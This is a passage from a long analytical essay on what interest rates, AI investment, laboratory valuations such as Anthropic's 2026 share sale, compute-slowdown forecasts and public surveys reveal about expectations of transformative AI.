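At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues calculated how much various beliefs about AI should have added to it, assuming a 15% chance that transformative AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would bring 30% growth.

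| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

In every row the increase is close to the average yearly chance that the AI arrives, because extinction and decades of 30% growth both make an extra dollar nearly worthless. For the same reason, the predicted rate hardly depends on how dangerous people think AI is. With the 45% forecast, raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

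Real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years and did not think it very likely even within 30 to 50. Sceptics quickly adopted the argument, and an appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites interest rates and asset prices as evidence that investors did not expect AGI. Chow and colleagues were more careful, noting that investors might be wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could make a lot of money.

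### Why real rates have risen since

Long-term real rates are now much higher. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds, which is the yearly return above inflation for someone who holds them to maturity, passed 3% in August 2026, close to its highest since the 2008 financial crisis, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). Ten-year real yields in Britain and Germany were also near their highest in more than a decade.

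If belief in transformative AI had caused the whole US increase of about 1.4 percentage points since 2022, the increase would correspond to roughly a one-in-four chance of arrival within 20 years. But the same model gives a rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI, so a rate just above 3% could also mean that investors expect almost nothing unusual. The first reading uses the change in the rate, and the second uses its level. Chow and colleagues preferred to compare changes because the simple model is known to predict levels that are too high.

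Other causes could also explain the increase. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, connects it with heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies. The US government expected to borrow $1.9 trillion in 2026, or about 6% of GDP. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. Asia Business Daily puts the total above $300 billion, presumably for a wider group of companies. It also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that the effect resembles that of increasing the supply of long-term government bonds by more than 10%. Lenders can charge higher interest when so many borrowers compete for the same savings.

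Economists had not settled the size of this effect by November. *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) describes experts disagreeing about how much the debts of hyperscalers, the few companies that build and rent out computing on the largest scale, affect US government borrowing costs. MacroBusiness' *AI debt binge puts upward pressure on interest rates* (2026) argues that these debts push rates up. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* instead attributes higher rates to government deficits and a loss of confidence in economic policy.

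Borrowing for data centres shows that companies expect to make money from AI, but it raises interest rates through a different mechanism from the one Chow and colleagues described. A company might borrow $30 billion because it expects steady demand for chatbots and coding tools. Interest rates would rise even if neither the company nor its lenders had considered 30% growth or extinction.

### Bond yields around model releases

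Researchers can't isolate the effect of AI on the level of interest rates because too many other things affect it, so later studies have looked at how yields change when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around the release of major models. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and the July 2026 revision covers 30 dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

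Bond yields fell after AI releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The Ramsey rule implies that yields should rise if a release makes transformative AI seem closer.

To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi picked 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured yields around them. Within 15 trading days on either side, the changes were as extreme as those around the real releases only about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Within 30 days, they were as extreme about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

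Andrews and Farboodi then grouped the releases by how forecasts of the date of the first general AI system moved on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the median forecast moved earlier, but showed no significant change around the other 13, where it moved later. This fall does not depend on any single release, though it stops being statistically significant if certain sets of two or three are left out.

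Share prices reacted less. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mostly moved as they did around random dates. Nvidia's share price changes so much from day to day that a small effect would be hard to detect, but there was no sign of a large one.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, checked the result with a narrower window of three days. They used estimates of the "natural" real rate, the short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. This rate rose by about 1.2 percentage points between its low in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around 26 model releases. News about the government's budget explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their result shows that the fall in yields is not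 simply a product of long windows, in which other news can intervene, but it is not independent confirmation because they used nearly the same releases and the same bond market as Andrews and Farboodi.

How yields respond to a model's release may also depend on the kind of model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

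### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Under the Ramsey rule, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or less danger. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that, to explain the fall, the average release would have had to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth would total 1.5 points a year. It is hard to believe that investors who were watching AI improve became that much more pessimistic about growth, so Andrews and Farboodi considered other explanations.

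Interest rates could stay low even if people expect AGI, because the people who buy bonds may not be the people who expect to gain from AI. An office worker who thinks a machine will take her job in five years should save more, even if the economy is about to boom. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, and the rate on safe bonds falls while total output grows. In a more optimistic version by Ricardo Caballero of MIT, AI makes the rich richer, and the supply of savings rises because they save a larger share of their income.

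Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), suggest that good news about AI makes the US government a safer borrower, since a larger economy would pay more tax. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts against this idea, though not decisively.

Investors may also expect AI to reduce inflation. Yields on ordinary long-term bonds fell more than yields on inflation-linked ones, as would happen if investors had lowered their inflation forecasts. They could expect lower inflation from better software alone. So although Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, their results more directly support the weaker claim that news about AI affects how investors value the distant future.

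### Whether believers could move the rate

Bond traders may not have thought about AGI, though Chow and colleagues argued that traders have noticed less obvious things. In 1954, after the first tests of a new hydrogen bomb, the economist Armen Alchian saw that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461%, although the government had kept the use of lithium secret. The comparison is weaker because some people already knew about the lithium, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Traders who misjudge the date may also not find out for decades.

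By 2026 it was no longer plausible that traders had ignored AI altogether. The bond manager PIMCO argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may lower real rates, while a Reuters columnist thinks a long productivity boom is already raising them. Federal Reserve officials also disagree. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr slightly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity, whereas Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to hold down inflation. These disagreements are mostly about faster productivity growth, not 30% growth or extinction. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

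Even a trader sure that rates are too low may be unable to profit. The usual bet is to borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back after rates rise and their price falls. For a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would lower the price by about 60%. But a one-point fall would raise it by about 20% and wipe out a trader who had put up collateral worth 20% of the position. If rates fell first, someone who correctly expects AGI in 2036 could be bankrupt by 2028. To move rates, believers would also have to outweigh everybody else in a market where private investors held about $17 trillion of US government debt in 2023.

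The winnings from this bet will also matter little if AI makes everyone rich, and not at all if it kills everyone. The trader has to collect before either happens, which requires other investors to change their minds in time. Chow and colleagues suggested that believers could instead borrow money and spend it now, which makes sense for them even if the market never corrects. However, few people can borrow for 30 years at anything like the US government's rate.

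Someone who made the bet in January 2023 would have done well, because the rise in real rates since then would have cut the price of such a fund by roughly a quarter. That figure leaves out the costs of holding the position. The gain doesn't show that the trader was right about AGI, because rates may have risen for the other reasons above.

The objection based on inequality is the hardest to judge. Chow and colleagues argued that a rich minority would be enough to move interest rates, because wealthy people's decisions have more effect on markets, and that growth of 30% could not happen without benefiting most people. The first argument is weaker if the winners hold their wealth in AI companies and leave government bonds to pension funds and worried workers. The second is about the years after transformative AI arrives, but people decide how much to save before then, without knowing whether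 they will be among the winners.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth takes different forms, and that it lowers the value of an extra dollar only if people run out of good ways to spend it. If AI produced a drug that added 30 healthy years to a life, even rich people might save to buy it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep real rates low in a boom, although the risk of extinction would still raise them.

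### Why share prices say less

A share is worth the company's future profits, discounted to today. Good news about AI can raise those profits, but if the argument about interest rates is right, it also raises the discount rate. Suppose a company's profits grow as fast as the economy forever, and investors require the real interest rate plus 3 points for the risk. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, the share is worth 25 times yearly profit whatever the growth rate, because the two effects cancel. If θ is 2, raising growth from 2% to 4% lowers the price from about 17 times yearly profit to 12.5 times.

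Hope of an AI boom and fear of extinction would both raise interest rates, but they could move share prices in opposite directions. Hope might raise share prices, while fear would lower them because shares are worth nothing if AI kills everyone. A company could also build AGI without its shareholders getting rich, if a government seized the technology or competitors copied it. For years, the leading laboratories were not listed on a stock exchange.

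A high share price can also reflect expectations of ordinary growth. Suppose a company makes a profit of $10 billion a year, and investors expect that to grow by 20% a year for a decade, to about $62 billion. If they think the shares will then sell for 20 times profit, and they require a return of 10% a year, the company is worth about $480 billion now, or 48 times its current profit. Large technology companies have sometimes grown that fast without AGI.

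### What prices can reveal

A 30-year rate just over 3% makes it unlikely that the people who own most of the world's wealth think transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within ten years. If they did, long-term real rates should be several percentage points higher, unless they also expected new goods or extreme inequality to keep saving worthwhile.

But market prices cannot show whether investors see no chance of AGI or a moderate one. A one-in-five chance of transformative AI within 20 years adds only about 1.1 percentage points to interest rates, and the natural rate of interest has recently risen by about that much for reasons economists mostly can't identify. Many funders would consider a one-in-five chance more than enough reason to pay for AGI research.

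Interest rates also reflect belief in explosive growth or extinction, which is not the same as belief in AGI. A machine could do most intellectual work while energy shortages, slow regulators or a lack of robots held growth to 4% a year. With θ at 1, certainty of 4% growth would add only two percentage points to interest rates, and a 10% chance would add 0.2. An investor could therefore expect AGI by 2030 and still accept today's rates.

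The rise in real interest rates makes research with distant benefits harder to fund, whatever caused it. A foundation that could earn 1.6% above inflation on safe bonds in 2022 can now earn 3%, so a project whose benefits are 20 years away needs about 1.3 times the chance of success it needed then to justify the same investment.

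## Record investment and doubt about returns since 2023

It is hard to tell from bond yields whether investors expect AGI, but since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, investors have argued openly about whether spending on AI will pay. Before then, people who declined to fund AGI research mostly thought it would not work for a long time. By 2024, many of the best-known doubters accepted that AI was useful but questioned whether it would ever earn back the cost of the chips and data centres. That cost was growing quickly, and at the start of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of roughly $650 billion for the year, most of it for AI.

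### How the question changed

In June 2024, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated that customers would have to spend $600 billion on AI to justify one year's chip purchases, a larger figure than he had given in 2023. He started from Nvidia's chip sales, which he expected to reach a rate of $150 billion a year. He doubled that to $300 billion because chips are about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again because the companies that use the computing need to make a profit too. Even with generous guesses, he could find only about $100 billion in AI sales. The $600 billion is what the chips must earn over their whole lives, so comparing it with a single year's sales makes sense only if companies keep buying chips at the same rate.

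Goldman Sachs published a report that month called *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* In it, Jim Covello, the bank's head of stock research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add about 0.9% to American output over ten years, while Goldman economist Joseph Briggs expected 6.1%. Both figures are far below what people who expect AGI within the decade would predict.

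In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. DeepSeek said the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research. Nvidia then lost 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, in a day. The shareholders who sold were worried that laboratories would need fewer chips. Faster technical progress had made them doubt the returns more, even though the lower cost of making good models could have been taken as a sign that AGI was closer.

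GPT-5 disappointed many users when it was released in August 2025, because they had expected a much larger improvement. Critics took this disappointment as evidence that bigger models had stopped getting much better. Their doubt was about the method of building bigger models, and results from 2026 have counted against it. In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI.

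### Laboratories with nothing to sell

While some investors worried about revenue, others invested billions of dollars in laboratories that had none. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which says its first product will be a safe superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion within months and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025 before releasing anything.

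A venture fund that requires a return of 30% a year over eight years needs a $32 billion company to be worth about $260 billion on average by the end of that period. If success would make Safe Superintelligence worth $2 trillion, the fund needs a 13% chance of success to earn that return, ignoring any new shares the company sells in the meantime. In 2007 Richard Loosemore complained that no AGI project could show investors a working prototype. Sutskever had no prototype of a superintelligence either, but he had helped to build systems that made other people rich, and investors accepted that record instead.

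Some of this money went to people who thought the leading laboratories were using the wrong method. Sutskever said in late 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, in which new ideas would matter more than bigger computers. Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

Doubt about neural networks left them with little funding in the 1970s, but recent doubt about language models created a market for alternatives. Investors in this market did not need to doubt language models very much. LeCun's backers valued AMI Labs at around $4.5 billion, including the money they invested, and a later share sale valued Anthropic at more than 300 times as much. At the lower price, AMI Labs could be a sensible investment even for somebody who thinks LeCun is probably wrong.

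### Contracts that mention AGI

Some payments and rights in OpenAI's contracts depended on AGI, so the parties had to decide what would count as AGI and who would judge. Under the early agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's board would decide when it had built AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover it. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that in 2023 the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to produce about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's earliest investors. Under that definition, anyone who doubted that OpenAI's systems could produce such profits also had to doubt that they would reach AGI, even if the models kept improving.

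OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI, and Microsoft would stop receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue after verification. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would continue until 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a fixed total.

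Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion when "certain conditions" were met. The announcement did not name the conditions, but The Information had reported that they might include a stock market listing or AGI, which is much harder to verify. Microsoft and OpenAI tried three times to write an AGI clause and then mostly gave up, which suggests that doubt about the term has practical consequences even for companies that expect the technology.

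### Burry, Chanos and Marcus

Newspapers often group Michael Burry, Jim Chanos and Gary Marcus together as AI sceptics, but their claims differ.

Burry, an investor who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, wrote in November 2025 that large technology companies were overestimating how long their equipment would last. He argued that this led them to understate depreciation, the yearly cost they record as equipment wears out. A company that buys $10 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years records $1.7 billion a year. If the chips are useful for only three years, the true cost is $3.3 billion a year, and the company has overstated its yearly profit by $1.7 billion. Burry estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by a total of $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His argument is a reason to doubt returns but is not evidence against AGI.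 Rapid progress in AI would strengthen it if old chips became obsolete sooner.

Chanos, a short seller (an investor who bets that share prices will fall), also doubts the returns. He found it odd that sellers of computing kept subsidising buyers if demand was really infinite. Nvidia, for example, had announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Sales are a poor measure of demand if customers can pay only with their supplier's money.

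Marcus has argued for years that larger language models will not by themselves lead to AGI, and he called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He has also predicted that laboratories with similar models would cut prices until none made much money, and compared OpenAI to the failed office company WeWork. The better models of 2026 are evidence against some versions of his claim about method, but not against his prediction about profits, because several laboratories have such models.

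### Whether customers make money from AI

Returns on AI investment ultimately depend on customers, and most of them have struggled to profit from AI. *Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 study by economists, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. For most of the past period the survey covered, AI systems could not do long tasks on their own, so the results may understate what companies gain now.

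Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, describes budgets "built around press releases and fear of falling behind". In 2025, the payments company Klarna admitted it had relied too heavily on AI for customer service, and it planned to hire people again. Stringham sees clearer gains in duller work, such as sorting a new client's documents in less than a day instead of a week. He advises companies on how to use AI, so he benefits if readers think others are doing it badly.

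Customers' spending is easier to measure than their gains. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 companies were each paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year by the time of its October prospectus, up from 950 in September 2025. Managers may overspend for a year because they fear their competitors. They are less likely to keep increasing the budget for years if they see no benefit, but most of these customers have not yet had to make that choice.

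### Why OpenAI put off its share sale

OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. OpenAI filed confidential papers with the American regulator in June and said a sale might "be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Later that month, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI might wait until 2027. Its advisers had warned that unstable technology shares could put off ordinary investors. Altman reportedly wanted a valuation of $1 trillion; investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

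In September Altman gave a different reason, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were moving irresponsibly fast. Altman also said in the interview that he was happy to work on safety "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

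The September alarm can't explain why OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June, though it may have added a reason or settled the matter. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, takes the safety fears seriously but wonders whether they are easier to talk about than present problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower development that weekend, and his company went ahead with its sale. However, PYMNTS got the June account third-hand from unnamed people. If it is accurate, OpenAI was worried about the price it would get. Neither that worry nor the safety alarm suggests that anyone there had begun to doubt AGI.

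### The November survey

Bank of America asks fund managers every month how they are investing. Its November 2026 survey, conducted from the 6th to the 12th, heard from 169 people who managed $461 billion. 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026) reports that the "net overweight" in technology fell from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly fall since June 2006. This figure is the percentage of managers whose funds hold a larger share of technology than the market index they are compared with, minus the percentage whose funds hold a smaller share. In November, more managers were still above their index than below it.

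Chance alone could make the net figure differ by up to about 20 points between two separate samples of this size, so the fall of 25 points probably reflects a real change. The managers' other answers pointed the same way:

- A record net 38% said that companies were investing too much.
- 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.
- Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).
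- 38% named hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis, ahead of lending by private funds at 30%.
- 34% chose an AI bubble as the biggest unlikely-but-serious danger to markets (EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026)).

Bank of America's strategist, Michael Hartnett, interpreted the answers as a call for companies to pause the expansion of AI spending. But the managers were not preparing for a disaster. Only 3% predicted a recession, and they held just 3.6% of their assets in cash, less than in October. In the week to 11 November, investors put $2.6 billion more into technology funds than they took out.

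None of these questions was about AGI. A manager who expected AGI in 2029 could still say that companies were building data centres too soon, paying too much for them, or borrowing too heavily. Politics may also have influenced the managers. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) says that Reuters linked the shift to fears that data-centre investment would slow after the American midterm elections. The survey is strong evidence of doubt about returns over the next year or so, but it gives very little indication of when investors expect AGI.

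### Anthropic's sale in the same week

Bank of America published the survey on Tuesday 17 November. On Wednesday evening Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had given investors, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). The shares opened on Thursday at $111.50 (Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026)) and closed just above $97, up 17% from the IPO price. That close valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion.

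Anthropic first sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, already a record. The final total was 15% higher, at 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. An increase of 15% is the usual size of the extra allotment that banks may buy when demand is strong.

The rest of the market was falling. Chip shares had lost 27% between early October and 16 November. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, worries about AI pushed the main American indexes to seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Asian markets dropped by up to 4% the next morning.

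A record sale can coincide with record doubt because the sale needs only some investors to buy. Anthropic sold only about 6% of itself, so it needed buyers for $93.5 billion in a market worth many trillions. Investors who thought the price absurd could stay out without lowering it, but their views still count in the survey. Investors may also prefer a laboratory with fast-growing sales to the companies that build its data centres, since the laboratory benefits if too many data centres make computing cheap.

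The price also seems a weaker sign of enthusiasm when compared with earlier expectations. In October, Tully had written that Anthropic would likely be valued at between $1.8 trillion and $2 trillion. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it was aiming for at most $1.4 trillion. The shares sold above Anthropic's range, but that range was lower than many people had expected.

### What Anthropic would have to earn

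Anthropic's prospectus contained figures that supported both sides. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It reported a loss of about $80 billion, but $72 billion of this was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes convertible into its shares. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, removes that charge and finds an operating loss of over $8 billion. Anthropic's preferred measure shows a profit of $1.6 billion, largely because it also excludes staff pay in shares. That pay uses no cash but reduces each shareholder's stake.

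To judge a price of $1.5 trillion, an investor has to estimate future revenue, the share of it that will become profit, and what other investors will pay for each dollar of profit. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, work backwards from a valuation of $2 trillion:

1. Investors want 10% a year, so the company must be worth $3.2 trillion after five years.
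2. Large technology companies sell for 21.3 times their expected yearly profit, so Anthropic needs a profit of $151 billion.
3. It keeps 30% of revenue as operating profit and pays 21% of that in tax, which leaves 23.7% of revenue.

Bernstein and Cummings conclude that Anthropic would need revenue of $519 billion in 2031. But their assumptions give about $640 billion, and $519 billion is close to the result without tax. The table repeats the calculation for other valuations and margins.

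| Operating margin | Revenue needed in 2031 at $1.5 trillion (sale price) | At $1.75 trillion (first-day close) | At $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $720 billion | $840 billion | $960 billion |
| 30% | $480 billion | $560 billion | $640 billion |
| 40% | $360 billion | $420 billion | $480 billion |

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. To reach $480 billion in 2031, revenue would have to grow by about 48% a year. It grew by almost that much in the third quarter alone, but that was a sharp slowdown from about 147% in the quarter before. If investors in 2031 still expected fast growth and paid 30 times profit, $340 billion in revenue would be enough.

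Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for valuing companies, valued the company at $1.48 trillion before the sale, almost exactly the eventual price. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports that he assumed revenue near $1 trillion by 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a required return of 9.74% a year. No company had that much revenue in 2025. His estimates of 2036 revenue ranged from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

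Others reached very different conclusions about the same company. The research firm New Constructs thought it might be worth $144 billion, and said that a price of $2 trillion required twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 (Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, refuses to forecast because, he argues, nobody can say what the AI industry will look like in five years. He is right that the arithmetic adds little if the revenue is a guess. But a buyer has to guess anyway, and working backwards from the price at least shows how much the buyer must assume to justify it.

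The price could be justified without AGI. Revenue of $480 billion is about 3% of what American employers spend on pay and benefits, and companies might pay that much for software that only helps their staff. The price also suggests that investors saw little chance of AGI bringing its owner enormous profits. If they thought Anthropic had even a one-in-five chance of being worth $20 trillion in 2031, that chance alone would be worth about $2.5 trillion today at a 10% annual return. Buyers at $83 must have thought this outcome less likely, or expected competitors or governments to take most of the gains.

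### What a spending cut would do to progress

On 21 November, the day after Anthropic's mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and with share prices falling, the LessWrong user Pretentious Penguin (2026) posted *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?* The post describes a world in which artificial superintelligence (ASI) is one to five years away if investment continues, but nobody will pay for enough computing. It got no replies, though some researchers had already worked on the question.

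Companies can spend less without reducing the amount of computing power in the world. Suppose they own 100 units and buy another 100 this year, for a total of 200. If they buy only 70 next year instead of a planned 200, they will have 270, ignoring chips that wear out. Their computing power will grow by 35% instead of 100%. Even a severe cut would therefore slow progress rather than reverse it.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how much AI progress would slow if computing grew more slowly. It measures progress by METR's time horizon. A model has a time horizon of two hours at 50% reliability if it succeeds at half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The paper assumes that the horizon depends on the computing used for training and on the quality of the algorithms, and that better algorithms themselves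 come from spending on computing. Both computing and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, the horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of computing, so if computing doubled half as often, the horizon would too.

The effect of a slowdown depends on how far there is to go. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, used a doubling time of 218 days in one forecast. With that figure and Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a model would need this long to reach tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours):

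| How often computing doubles, compared with the past trend | Starting from 8-hour tasks | Starting from 1-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As often | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Three-quarters as often | 3.5 years | 5.9 years |
| Half as often | 5.2 years | 8.8 years |
| A quarter as often | 10.5 years | 17.6 years |

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its future computing and found that AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implied. The delay is long partly because the tasks models can do at 80% reliability are shorter than those they can do at 50%, so they have further to improve. OpenAI expected its computing to keep growing, only more slowly than before, and a cut forced by investors would slow that growth further.

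The estimate depends heavily on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress speeds up without more computing. METR was less pessimistic in its paper. It expected limits on computing to slow progress somewhat, but thought that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss and that AI would automate much of AI research once models could handle tasks of tens of hours. In an earlier paper, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether researchers' work can replace computing, and got opposite answers from two versions of their analysis. Whitfill and colleagues' assumption has some support for now, because the models failed to match a human training method in Epoch AI's October test.

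Funding could also matter less than the table suggests if laboratories protected their research. A company short of computing power can raise prices, serve fewer free users and use the freed chips for training. That would help for a while, but the company would lose some customers.

### Revenue instead of faith

In 2001 Webmind closed within months of losing its investors, but Anthropic could last much longer without new investment. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that before the share sale. The business brought in about $3.5 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and its computing costs fell from more than 250% of revenue to 48%. By then, revenue from customers covered those costs, and customers can renew their contracts without believing in AGI.

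Anthropic's shareholders also have little power over its research. The founders control 50.1% of the votes, which Damodaran criticises harshly. New shareholders who think AGI is a fantasy can sell their shares, but they can't make the company work on something else, as Founders Fund or a DARPA official might have done. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to use its models to build better ones, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if this plan failed.

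Anthropic's spending commitments are the main weakness in this argument. Tully counts $630 billion in computing contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Bernstein and Cummings, who seem to include more contracts, find $795 billion over ten years, of which $516 billion is mostly impossible to cancel. Spread evenly, the $516 billion is about $52 billion a year, against revenue of $67 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic could pay this from present sales, but would have only about $15 billion a year left for staff, research and everything else before using its savings. If sales stopped growing, it would have to raise more money from investors after a few years, when they would be least willing to provide it.

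Even with its revenue, Anthropic still depends on investors' confidence in the companies that supply its computing. Amazon, Microsoft and others build many of the data centres it uses, and some borrow heavily to do so. If buyers of their bonds lose confidence, Anthropic will have less computing to rent. Five customers also provide a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and Damodaran warns that companies may cut their AI budgets in a recession.

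Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs have no such sales. They depend on investors, as DeepMind did in 2013. A long loss of confidence would therefore probably harm them sooner than it would harm Anthropic, even though investors are complaining about the cost of language models and these laboratories are looking for alternatives.

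## What the public expects, and whether it affects funding

Public opinion could affect how much money AI research gets, because people vote, buy shares, give to charity and live near data centres. In 2018, Americans expected something close to AGI decades sooner than AI researchers did, contrary to the common belief that the public doubts AGI more than experts do. Later surveys are harder to interpret, partly because the two groups were rarely asked the same question.

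### When people expect AGI

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each task. The median answers, published in the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were only slightly more cautious, at 50% by 2028.

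AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2061. Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers using the method from that survey and found that the public gave it an even chance by 2026. Toby Walsh found a smaller gap, with the median reader of a news article about AI giving an even chance by 2039 and the median expert by 2061.

Different definitions could explain part of the gap, because the researchers in 2016 had to imagine machines that beat all humans at every task. Zhang and Dafoe thought the gap was too large for definitions to explain, citing a 2017 pilot survey in which Americans gave a 44% chance by 2027 to AI with the intelligence of an average person. But that definition is no stricter than the one in their main survey, so the pilot doesn't show how the public would have answered the researchers' question. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues provide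 better evidence in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). In late 2019 they asked machine learning researchers about machines that could do "every or almost every task" people can do, and the researchers still gave an even chance by 2060. At least part of the gap therefore probably reflected a real difference in expectations.

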